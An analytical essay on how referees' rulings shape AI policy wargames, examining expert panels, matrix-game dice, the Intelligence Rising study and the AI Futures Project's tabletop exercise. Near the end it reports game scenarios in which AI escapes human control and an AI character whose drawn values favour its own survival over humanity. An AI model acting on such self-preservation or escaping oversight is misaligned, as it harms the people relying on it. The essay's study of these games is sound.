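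In an AI exercise, an analyst could take a few minutes after each ruling to ask the referee which other outcomes she had considered, what she expected the players to do next and why. Her answers would need some caution, because if people don't know their own motives, she doesn't know hers either. In a chart at the end of his notes, Downes-Martin concedes that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable and that analysts can't use them directly. The outcomes the referee considered and rejected are safer evidence than her reasons, particularly if she writes them down before she sees what the players do.

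The argument goes too far when it calls adjudicators unskilled by definition, because many parts of a new crisis, such as the workings of a trade ministry, are familiar. But the argument fits AI exercises better than most military games, because the unfamiliar part, what the AI systems can do, affects nearly every other ruling.

### Whether the players' decisions are enough

Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication in the Naval War College's wargaming department, took a more relaxed view at a forum in February 2022. He said that if you concentrate on what the adjudicators produce instead of what the players decide, you have "got your eye on the wrong ball" (summarised in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). On this view, a ruling only has to be plausible enough to give the players their next problem.

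Neither man would treat a ruling as a forecast, but they disagree about whether the players' decisions can be considered separately from the rulings. At the same forum Will Startin, who designs games for the Navy Warfare Development Command, said that players' decisions have to affect events and that events have to influence the next decisions. Without that loop there would be no game. Because of it, the referee's beliefs also influence the players' decisions from the second move on.

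Suppose a foreign government asks an American AI company to accept inspectors at its largest data centre. If the referee rules that the company refuses, the player acting as US president may threaten its federal contracts. If she rules that it accepts, the player may ask the foreign government to open its own laboratories in return. After ten sessions with a referee who always rules for refusal, an accurate list of presidential decisions would make presidents look coercive, though much of that pattern would come from her rulings.

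Pellegrino's view therefore works for decisions made before any ruling, and for later ones if the report states the ruling that prompted them. For example, "eight presidents in ten threatened the company" is a reasonable finding about players only if the report adds that they were faced with a refusal, which then works like a premise. Pellegrino also said that the white cell's members are not players. Startin said that the white cell is a player in his games, and that his command had built in checks and balances for that reason.

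Some evidence favours players' decisions more than Downes-Martin does. Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations*, compared ways of predicting what the parties to six conflicts had decided. People who read a description and used their judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, and game theorists 37 per cent. When groups role-played the conflict, their decisions matched the real one 64 per cent of the time. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *The Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that experts were right 32 per cent of the time and novices 29 per cent, while guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

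These results support Downes-Martin's doubts about experts but count against his doubts about players. However, the role-players dealt directly with one another until they reached a decision, with no referee ruling on a series of moves along the way, so the method did well where adjudicators had little to decide. Adjudicators would have far more to decide in an exercise that covers five years of AI development, and Green's figures don't measure how accurate the players' decisions would be after several rounds of rulings.

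### An expert cell with two hours

The forum proceedings also show how the Naval War College's expert cell works. A typical large game there lasts five days, but briefings take up most of the first day and presentations take up the last. With two moves a day, the adjudicators have about two hours to rule on each, usually around midday, and if they finish late, the next move starts late. Playing one move a day would give them more time, but Pellegrino warned that players and experts would tire.

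In one recent game, Global 14B, the players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The adjudicators had to turn these into a coherent account of events, and produced 214 items of feedback, roughly one for every three orders. They received the orders through a tool that resembles an email system with maps. Sorting and sequencing the orders could take up to a third of the available time.

If a move of that size had to fit into two hours, sorting the items could leave only 80 minutes to rule on all 214. Ten groups of experts working in parallel would then have less than four minutes per item, which is too little for much debate. The college sometimes seats its experts by type of warfare or by region, so whoever knows the subject best probably decides many outcomes, with little challenge from the rest of the room. In an AI exercise with one chip specialist on the panel, she may in practice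 make every ruling about chips alone, although the report will present them as the panel's rulings.

Merging orders also involves judgement, because somebody has to decide which orders belong together and which matter enough to mention. If a player tells an AI company to prepare secretly for inspectors and the feedback omits this, she will probably assume the order did nothing.

Each team then receives a situation report with its own partial version of events, and players and adjudicators begin to argue. Pellegrino calls these arguments "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). The players are experts too, so when the report contradicts their expectations, they conclude that the adjudicators don't know what they are doing. The adjudicators, who can see everything, think the same of the players. Some players stop engaging because they think the game no longer resembles reality.

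A dispute like this can have two causes. Suppose inspectors find a data centre that the company has hidden, and the company's player objects that they could never have found it. The referee may know that an employee tipped them off, which the player will learn only at the end, or she may have more faith in inspectors than he does. The dispute is evidence of her beliefs only in the second case. At the college, the players and the adjudicators may never meet, so an analyst can learn little from a complaint made during play unless someone returns to it after the hidden facts come out.

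Startin's command gives its experts far more time. Its teams play by email, with two weeks to prepare a move, and the adjudicators have another two weeks to rule on it. A lead adjudicator checks whether the rulings are fair and defensible, and the staff can show players the assumptions and source documents behind them. At this pace, recent games have had only two moves. An organiser who has government officials for a single afternoon can't work this way, but one running a series could rule on the difficult moves between sessions.

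### Rules that nobody has written down

Even a free ruling follows rules, which Pellegrino said come from the expert's own experience and so vary with experts' careers. He acknowledged that practitioners in his own field learned their craft in peacetime and apply it to a theory of war, and he doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea.

Two well-informed experts could easily apply opposite rules of thumb to the request for inspectors. An arms-control specialist might expect companies to accept inspectors once the procedures protect trade secrets and competitors face the same demand. Her precedent would be the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had the American chemical industry's support and has let international inspectors into private chemical plants since 1997. A lawyer for biotechnology firms might expect a company whose value lies in its secrets to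 resist, and its government to back it. He would be thinking of 2001, when the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because of the risk to confidential business information.

Either expert could give a ruling in one confident sentence, and the players would take it as professional knowledge. An organiser can find the rule behind the ruling by changing one detail at a time. For example, the organiser could ask whether the lawyer would still rule for refusal if the inspectors came from an allied country, if they saw only electricity and chip records, or if the company's main competitor had already agreed. The answers may surprise the lawyer, and after five or six such questions the organiser has a rough written rule that other experts can dispute and the next referee can apply.

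### From the matrix game to open debate

In a matrix game, people must state their reasons before the ruling. OpAnalytics dates Engle's design of the game to the early 1990s, but Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016) gives a British wargamer's recollection of coming across it in 1988.

Engle's shortest rules, on the web page *free engle matrix games*, have almost no structure. Anyone may say what happens next, and anyone who dislikes it may demand a roll of two dice. If the roll is below 7, the event does not happen and cannot happen later in the game. In the more common form, where a referee sets the odds, a player gives three reasons for an outcome and the others may propose a different outcome. In the oldest version, each player rolled for his own argument, and those who failed dropped out until one was left.

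Teaching games often give the facilitator a larger role. In George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), each team argues for or against an action, and the facilitator assigns a modifier based on the strength of the arguments and the difficulty of the action. If an action needs several countries, such as joint sanctions, the facilitator first asks each team whether it will take part, so a player who hasn't negotiated with the other teams beforehand may not get to roll.

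In his talk at the 2022 forum, "Leaving the Matrix Behind", CNA's lead wargame designer, Jeremy Sepinsky, described debate-style adjudication. The experts discuss the outcome openly, the players explain and defend what they intended, and the group compromises on a plausible result. He recommended it for small groups and for new subjects, where nobody knows which quantities a model should contain. It also suits games in which players need to see how the ruling was reached.

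Like Downes-Martin, Sepinsky thinks people can't predict their own future decisions, but he draws the more reassuring conclusion that the players' errors outweigh any error in the combat results, so a more detailed model would hardly improve the game's story. *Is It a Wargame?* (Sepinsky, 2021) also rejects the idea that more detail is the key to a better wargame. This argument is persuasive for missile exchanges but less so for a ruling on whether an AI system can automate research, because that ruling changes what every player is deciding about.

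His talk set out no fixed order of speaking and no dice rule, so the facilitator decides when the debate is over and what the group agreed. Debate also takes time. CSIAC lists slowness as a weakness of free adjudication and says that open discussion extends this weakness from the referees to everyone in the room. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory uses debate for what it calls "discover" games and expects only observations from them.

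### Inspectors at the data centre

Dice make it easier to see how much an argument changes the odds. If the request for inspectors succeeds on a roll of 7 or more with two dice, the company accepts 58 per cent of the time, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls total at least 7. The facilitator could then add one to the roll for each accepted argument and subtract one for each accepted counter-argument. Matrix-game players use modifiers like this. In balagan.info's *ww2 battle resolution for engle matrix games*, an argument that helps a force can add one to its battle dice.

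The player making the request argues that a competitor has already let inspectors in, and that these inspectors would see chip records but never the AI model itself. The company's player replies that foreign engineers could learn trade secrets from the layout of the building. If the facilitator accepts all three points, the request has one net argument in its favour. It then succeeds on a roll of 6 or more, which raises its chance to 72 per cent.

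| Net accepted arguments | Roll needed | Chance that the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 83% |
| +3 | 4 or more | 92% |

Starting from 58 per cent means assuming that a company with valuable secrets will probably let foreigners in when nobody has given a good reason either way. The same figure would apply to a minister who wants to hold a press conference, unless the facilitator adjusts it for difficulty, and any adjustment is a free ruling within the dice rule.

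The facilitator also decides what counts as an argument, and the speaker's status can affect that decision. She may well count a former ambassador's claim that no government would let its inspectors sign the company's secrecy agreement, but she may call the same claim a detail if a junior analyst makes it. The chance would then stay at 72 per cent instead of falling to 58. E. Paul Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making*, gave problems to bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. The crews were more likely to adopt a correct answer when the pilot had it than when the gunner did.

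Even when the facilitator is fair, a fluent player can raise the count by splitting one reason into two, saying first that inspections would reassure investors and then that they would lower the cost of capital. If the facilitator accepts both, the chance rises from 72 to 83 per cent, though the second reason adds little to the first. In *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?* (Anderson and Kilduff, 2009), small groups solved mathematical problems. Members with dominant personalities seemed more competent to the others than they were. On 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one suggested.

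Beliefs that everyone shares are harder to notice, because only the arguments players voice affect the dice roll. If all the players assume that inspectors could never detect a hidden training run, none of them will argue that the company might refuse for fear of being caught. Knowledge that only one person holds can also stay out of the discussion. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, more than four groups in five chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided so that no member alone could tell who was best, fewer than a quarter did. Between them, the members of these groups had enough information to identify the best candidate, but they talked mainly about the facts they already had in common.

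Panel members can agree on a word but disagree about the odds. Mouat (2025) points out in slides on dice and adjudication that no adjective means a 30 per cent chance to most people. A panel may agree that the company is "unlikely" to accept while one member has 10 per cent in mind and another 40. The facilitator then chooses the number, although the panel believes it made the ruling.

### What a panel can average away

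Suppose instead that each expert writes down the chance that the company accepts, and the referee uses the average. Each expert's error, measured against some agreed reference, has two parts. One is a constant amount by which the whole panel is wrong on every move. The other varies from move to move, with variance σ². If the varying errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n experts is

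σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The formula comes from adding n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs of experts, each ρσ², then dividing by n². With five experts whose errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the variance falls to 0.2 of one expert's. If their errors correlate at 0.6, it falls only to 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68, which is about the variance you would get from one and a half independent experts.

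The figure of 0.6 is an illustration, though some correlation is likely among people who read the same forecasts. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave the variance at 0.6. Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 would do as well (0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6). This qualifies Sepinsky's claim that confidence in a ruling should rise with the number of experts and their knowledge. Beyond the first few members, a panel's diversity of thinking probably matters more than its size.

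The formula leaves out the constant error because averaging reduces the noise in experts' estimates but not a bias they all share. If every expert overstates the chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points, and individual estimates also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, one expert's typical (root-mean-square) error is 18 points. Averaging five experts' estimates, correlated at 0.6, reduces it to 17, and averaging an unlimited number of independent estimates would still leave an error of 15.

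They can also look more reliable than they are. In this example, the five estimates would usually have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, because part of each expert's error is shared. An analyst who assumed the experts' errors were independent would calculate a standard error of about 3 points for their average. The average's actual random error is about 8 points, not counting the 15 points of error that all five experts share.

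Voting can strengthen a shared leaning. Suppose a balanced referee would have the company refuse in half of all sessions, but a shared belief makes each expert favour refusal six times in ten. A single expert would rule for refusal in 60 of 100 sessions, while a majority vote of five experts would do so in about 68, even if they voted independently. The panel's rulings would be more consistent than any one member's, but further from the balanced result.

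Real panels talk before they rule, and experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions over several rounds. Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes small groups, drawn from either a liberal or a conservative city in Colorado, that discussed three issues, including a climate treaty. The liberal groups generally became more liberal, the conservative groups more conservative, and differences within each group shrank. A panel drawn from a few like-minded research organisations might shift towards more extreme views in the same way.

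Navajas and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. They put general-knowledge questions to more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual ones. The groups worked separately, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the others. They were also estimating facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Unlike a ruling on AI inspectors, a bad estimate of that kind is easy to recognise, and nobody's career depends on the answer.

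The experiments suggest a better procedure than having all the experts deliberate together. Each expert should write down numerical odds before anyone speaks. Six experts could then form two groups of three that debate and rule separately, so the organiser can see how much their rulings differ. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends bringing in diverse perspectives, debating them publicly and returning to important recommendations more than once. Public debate is probably safest after the experts have recorded their private estimates.

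None of this helps if all six panelists share the belief that decides the ruling. Specialists have a mixed record in forecasting AI, so another AI researcher may add little to a panel that already has three. For the request about inspectors, a better choice might be someone who has taken a chemical plant through an international inspection, even if she knows little about AI.

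## Intelligence Rising: a fixed technology tree with free rulings on policy

Intelligence Rising is an exercise about the race to advanced AI. Written rules determine which AI technologies exist and the order in which teams can reach them, while a facilitator rules on most of what governments do about them. The game grew out of the free-form role-plays run by Avin and colleagues, who met with several collaborators in Oxford in September 2019 to give it a structure. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a description by the Cambridge research centre where the project began, the written rules made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needed. The rules also built some of the facilitator's beliefs into the design, so those beliefs apply to every session.

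### How a turn works

The standard game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, often Alphabet and Tencent. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that more recent sessions have used OpenAI and DeepSeek and lasted four to five hours. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together.

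Each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, such as proposing a law, hacking a rival or trying to hire another company's researchers. It also assigns its researchers, counted in units of "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart of future AI technologies in which each advance unlocks later ones. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At the fourth and highest level, teams can pursue radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

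The game also tracks each team's budget, soft power (persuasion and influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. Discoveries raise these scores. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' briefing slides, an early language technology makes "automated propaganda" possible, which adds one point of soft power. Teams can keep their research and one of their two policy actions secret.

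Each die succeeds on a five or a six. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with n dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for one die, 70 per cent for three and 91 per cent for six.

A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by holding a three-point lead in one of the four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

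| Outcome | What the rules settle | What the facilitator settles |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI technologies come next | The tree and its prerequisites | Whether an outside group makes a discovery and publishes it |
| Whether a research project succeeds | Dice, according to talent | How wars, laws and scandals change a team's talent |
| Whether a policy action works | Two actions per turn, scores and dice | Which checks the action must pass, and what success achieves |
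| Whether a treaty holds | An optional secret choice to comply or defect | Whether to offer that choice, and how easy cheating is |
| Whether transformative AI is safe | A dice check, helped by safety research | How safe the system proves |
| Elections, public opinion and companies nobody plays | Very little | Nearly everything |

This makes the game semi-rigid, with rules for research and judgement for politics. But the two halves affect each other, because a free ruling can change how many dice a research project gets.

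### One game, ruling by ruling

Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's designers, facilitated one online game for five players from AI Safety Camp, a training programme. He and three of the players later published their recollections.

The player in charge of China secretly invested heavily in cyber power from the start. His rolls failed in the first two rounds, but according to the facilitator's summary, the investment still brought recurring benefits that grew into a powerful advantage. The players' briefing mentions no reward for a failed roll, so the benefits apparently came from the facilitator's own judgement about what investment in hacking should yield. This judgement mattered because a lasting lead in cyber power wins the game.

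The US team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research on AI capabilities. At the end of one turn, the facilitator explained that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, would continue that research anyway. Alphabet's player later said that worry about those companies was one of his reasons for breaking the agreement. He thought that if someone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet, because it had done the most safety research.

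The Alphabet player got his chance when China was close to winning on cyber power and the US team agreed to look away while Alphabet researched cyber weapons. He openly researched human-level decision-making instead, which put artificial general intelligence (AGI) within reach. He had wanted to keep this research secret but hadn't understood how. The facilitator wrote afterwards that he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could hide the project, but the move had caught him off guard.

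In the facilitator's account, the world turned against the United States, riots broke out, and a new president won the election largely because of the broken agreement. The China player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks. He recalls the facilitator telling him in a private call that other countries would condone military force. He attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the facilitator ruled that Alphabet had lost so many researchers that it had only one unit of talent left for its attempt at AGI. The attempt failed. One die gives a one-in-three chance of success, compared with 80 per cent for four dice. Alphabet's odds therefore depended on a free ruling about the attack and its casualties, even though the technology tree determined what it had to attempt.

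A list of the game's decisions would show only that a country attacked the company leading the race to AGI. The facilitators later reported that the runner-up attacked the front-runner in "quite a few" games. In this game, though, the facilitator had told the attacking player how the world would react before he decided. The player admits that he had earlier toyed with the idea of an invasion, and a foreign minister might have given him the same advice. But a minister could have been wrong about the world's reaction, which in the game was the facilitator's to decide.

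According to the facilitator, the new president retaliated with nuclear weapons. The US player who wrote an account mentions defending Alphabet but no nuclear strike. Although these accounts are unusually full, a reader can't tell from them whether a player or the facilitator made the most violent decision of the game.

### Forty-three games and three facilitators

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play. Three of its four authors facilitated the games. Shahar Avin ran 20, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some games counted more than once because they had more than one facilitator. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the collection of the facilitators' reflections.

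After each game the facilitators could fill in a form describing the participants, any changes to the format and the main events, and ranking how strongly 11 themes had featured, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games. Clients also received reports on about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator a document containing only their own forms, and each separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three then met to sort their answers into clusters and agree on labels.

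Having the facilitators answer separately was a sensible precaution, but it came late. They had been learning from one another's games for years, and the paper acknowledges that their reflections are therefore not independent. The forms also can't support some of the paper's claims about frequency on their own. The paper says several patterns occur in "most" games, which would mean at least 22 of the 43. Even if a pattern appeared on all 17 forms, the evidence for another five games would have to come from client reports or the facilitators' memories. The 17 games may not be typical either, since people are more likely to write up a game that interested them.

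Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, which limited diversity. They also report "small variations" in how they ruled, for example on the nationalisation of a company and on how safe an advanced AI system was.

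These variations may have had large effects, because nationalisation can decide who controls the leading project, and the safety ruling can decide whether everyone loses. Suppose one facilitator rules an AI system safe on a roll of four or more on a ten-sided die, while another requires seven or more. Over 20 rulings, an average of 14 systems would be safe under the first facilitator and 8 under the second. The paper doesn't report outcomes separately for each facilitator, so nobody can check whether anything like this happened.

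The players were a narrow group too. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, most participants worked or were training to work in AI development or governance. The authors think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic, and it probably did for actions concerning AI research. But it also means that players and facilitators often shared expectations, so a player who expected a race was unlikely to object when the facilitator described one.

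### A pace chosen to make a point

To make a point, the designers had AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the preprint of the same study, reports that the game's pace had since proved more accurate than those estimates.

The rules can contain a forecast even if nobody writes down a date. Suppose each turn represents two years, and a team puts three dice on the next level of the tree every turn and needs one success to advance. It succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so each level takes 1.4 turns on average, and all four levels take 5.7 turns, or about 11 years. With six dice, they take about nine years. If each turn represented four years, the three-dice team would need about 23 years, although the number of turns would be the same. The real game is more complicated, but its designers also have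 to fit the development of transformative AI into one afternoon, and the number of years they assign to a turn determines how fast that development is.

A fast pace made for a better lesson, and the designers could have chosen it for that reason whether real progress was going to be fast or slow. That the pace turned out to be accurate is therefore no evidence that they can predict AI progress. Their median estimate, which did express their beliefs, was less accurate than the game's pace. They had to rely on beliefs of that kind when they ruled on policy during play.

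The comparison also covers only part of the game. By 2024 the world had seen a few years of progress in language models but not the radical transformation at the top of the tree. And even if the designers had got the speed of every discovery right, they could still have ruled wrongly on whether Congress would block a nationalisation or China would attack a data centre.

With this luck, readers who dismissed the game in 2020 for assuming AI would advance too fast have less reason to do so now. But readers still can't tell how much the fast pace affected what happened in the games, because the study doesn't compare it with a slower one.

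### Why governments came out slow

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for. Policies tended to react to existing problems, and even forward-looking ones often fell short. They also report that the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Players could have prevented this by acting early, but because the game puts governments at a disadvantage from the start, its results are weak evidence that real governments are at one.

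The turn structure adds to it. A company does its most important work, research, by assigning talent, which uses neither of its two policy actions, while a government does most of its work through its two actions. In two years of game time, the US team might pass an AI law and negotiate with China, and then have no actions left for a cyberattack or a reckless company. In the online game, one US player realized that Alphabet was heading for AGI only after his team had used both its actions. He had about two minutes left, and thought afterwards that he could have blurted out an order to seize the company and let the facilitator decide whether it was legal.

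Simultaneous moves cause a further delay. If a company makes a discovery this turn, a government that didn't anticipate it can't respond until the next turn, two years later. In a five-turn game, that is a fifth of the simulated period. Real governments often take longer, but they sometimes pass emergency laws within weeks, and the turn structure leaves little room for this.

The facilitator can slow governments down further. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra check for opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's legal challenge. An extra check with the same odds would cut a 70 per cent chance of success to 49 per cent. One of the recurring trends the paper lists is that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West. There are good reasons to expect American resistance, such as the Supreme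 Court's 1952 ruling that stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. But the extra check builds that expectation into the game, so the trend can't count as independent support for it.

Some of the slowness surely came from the players. The facilitators say government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation, which isn't surprising when two or three people have about half an hour per turn to run a superpower. The study's list of participating groups includes AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses but has no category for government departments, though three games fall under "other". Experienced officials might have thought of more regulation, or warned that most of it would take years.

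The paper also supports its conclusion with history, citing the decades it took to make cars safer and the long period in which social media went unregulated. These examples are better evidence than the games, because nobody designed them to show that regulators are slow. In the online game, the US team started early and spent six years building an agreement. It failed partly because Alphabet defected and partly because the facilitator had companies outside the agreement keep going. Someone reading a form that recorded only the ending could easily classify this as a case of weak government.

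### Why several teams finished together

The facilitators also found that more than one team often developed transformative AI on the final turn. They call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". If this carried over to the real world, governments would need to prepare for several powerful AI systems with different owners.

Dice and turns could produce much of it. Suppose two companies each attempt the last step with three dice. Both succeed in about 50 per cent of games, exactly one succeeds in 42 per cent, and neither in 9 per cent. So when at least one company succeeds, both do slightly more than half the time. Because each turn covers two years, a company that finished 18 months before its rival would also count as finishing at the same time, although 18 months could be decisive if AI systems were speeding up AI research.

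The tree also keeps the teams close together. When one team publishes a discovery, others can build on it. The facilitator can also announce that an outside group has made a breakthrough, which the paper mentions as one way several firms come to attempt transformative AI at the same time. A facilitator who thinks AI secrets leak quickly might readily announce such breakthroughs, while one who thinks a leader can keep its advantage might never do so, and the same players could then produce a single winner.

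Players contribute by publishing, stealing research and pooling their cyber defences. They also know when the session is about to end, and a player on the last turn gains nothing by keeping researchers in reserve. A real company that spent everything on one attempt would face the consequences the following year. This difference could make simultaneous attempts more common in a four-hour game than in reality, even if the rulings were neutral.

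Each team that succeeds then rolls separately for safety, and the game also assumes that a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one developer but only 49 per cent with two. If the rule instead said that one safe system could contain an unsafe one, the chance with two developers would be 91 per cent. Experts disagree about which rule is closer to the truth. Players making the same decisions would learn that races are dangerous under the first rule and that competitors make the world safer under the second.

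Treaties have a similar problem. In the few games with an agreement to slow or share development, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. Even if four parties each independently comply four times in five, at least one will defect in 59 per cent of games. Asking probably also encourages defection, since it presents defecting as an ordinary option to someone who might not have considered it.

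The data can't separate the effects of the tree, the players and the facilitator. The same three people ran every game, and they made no major changes to the core rules during the period. The players varied, but the paper doesn't match their decisions to the rulings that prompted them. Separating these effects would at least require different referees to rule on the same moves.

Public accounts of the findings can easily omit these limits. Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about reckless competition in AI. Its article described the cards and dice but not the facilitators' free rulings. It also quoted Gruetzemacher saying that the race is very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. That may well be true, but in the online game the new president came to office through the facilitator's narration.

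### The policy tree and the missing evaluation

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree that drew on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI systems. If government players fail because they can't think of good policies, the tree's prepared options should help them act earlier. If they stay just as slow, the two-action limit or the facilitator's rulings become more likely explanations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used the policy tree, which keeps their sample consistent but prevents them from comparing games with and without it.

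CSER says organisers evaluate sessions through surveys before and after play, observation and the facilitator's own assessment, and that publications will follow shortly. The 2025 paper still described the evaluation of participants as forthcoming, and no such study seems to have appeared by October 2026. Surveys could show whether people learned something or changed their minds, but they would be a poor test of the rulings. One of the game's stated purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and a biased facilitator who tells stories well might achieve that. The objections players recorded in the early debriefs would be more useful for checking the rulings, especially if someone matched each objection to the ruling that provoked it.

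## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise: free rulings in a world of fast AI progress

In Intelligence Rising, dice rolls determine when a team reaches the next technology. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, runs a tabletop exercise in which AI instead advances at the speed the organisers have forecast, unless the players stop it. A facilitator decides much of what the players can do in response.

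The forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by about the end of the year. In one ending humanity loses control and dies out, and in the other the leading company slows down in time to prevent this.

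### What is settled before anyone moves

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. The scenario starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and can run its own copy. Research is speeding up in both projects.

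The organisers start the exercise in April 2027 because it is the last period in their scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before someone automates research engineering, and that no AI company will soon have good enough security to keep China out. After April 2027, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. The starting position therefore includes beliefs about institutions as well as about AI. A player who thinks the US government would have intervened a year earlier can't test that idea, because play begins after that point.

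In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes a session with about a dozen people in which he played the AI. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A member of the team behind the scenario facilitated.

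The organisers' description doesn't explain how players declare their moves or who settles disagreements. One player gave some detail in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026), a post about a different AI game. The player had tried both games and wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt both were limited by the "Game Master's time to make quick ad-hoc calls". Another commenter asked Kokotajlo about the rules, guessing that they were ready to publish.

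Facilitators in this exercise adjudicate freely and have little time for each ruling. If a facilitator spends ten minutes of each round on rulings, a dozen players get 50 seconds each. In that time she may have to decide whether a cyberattack works, whether the press finds out and how the Chinese government reacts. She will probably fall back on the story she knows best, and a facilitator from the AI Futures Project knows a very detailed one.

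### What the pace does to a government

The exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence. If each round stands for three months, a president has three rounds to act. If the same progress took three years, the president would have twelve. A treaty that takes two rounds to negotiate would use up two-thirds of the time in the first case and a sixth in the second, even if the players behaved the same way and the facilitator made the same rulings.

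Players who doubt the pace of AI progress still have to accept it during the exercise. One person who had read an earlier draft of the scenario, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, began to disagree with it at June 2027, when most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. The reader expected people still to be better at tasks lasting a week or more, partly because real-world feedback takes time and experiments on such tasks need a lot of computing power. If this reader played the head of the AI company, the research would still speed up on schedule.

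The organisers say every game is different and list the outcomes they have seen. The set-up explains some of these outcomes more than others.

| Outcome the organisers report | What the set-up contributes | What remains for players and the facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Most games end with superintelligence | AI follows the forecast pace | Whether anyone manages to stop it |
| The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't | A random draw of the AI's values | Whether people notice a problem and can correct it |
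| There are always cyberattacks | China has already stolen the model | Who attacks next, and what the attack achieves |
| Governments sometimes let the leading company take power | Only a few rounds in which to respond | How hard they try, and how quickly their orders take effect |
| China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games reach a world war | A close race between two nuclear powers | The decision to attack, and how others respond |

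The first outcome is nearly a premise of the exercise. The last depends much more on people's decisions, although a player may order an invasion because of what the facilitator has just said about the other side's progress.

### Dice for the AI's values

At the start of his game, Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI character wanted. The AI wasn't evil, but if it had to choose, it would put its own survival over doing right by humanity.

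Drawing the AI's values at random is a sensible precaution, because a facilitator who expects AI to turn on its makers can't just announce that it has. But somebody had to write the list of possible values and decide how likely each one was. If the chance of drawing dangerous values is one in two, about 15 of 30 games would start with a dangerous AI, compared with about five if the chance is one in six. A reader told only that AI often betrayed its makers wouldn't know which list and odds the organisers had used.

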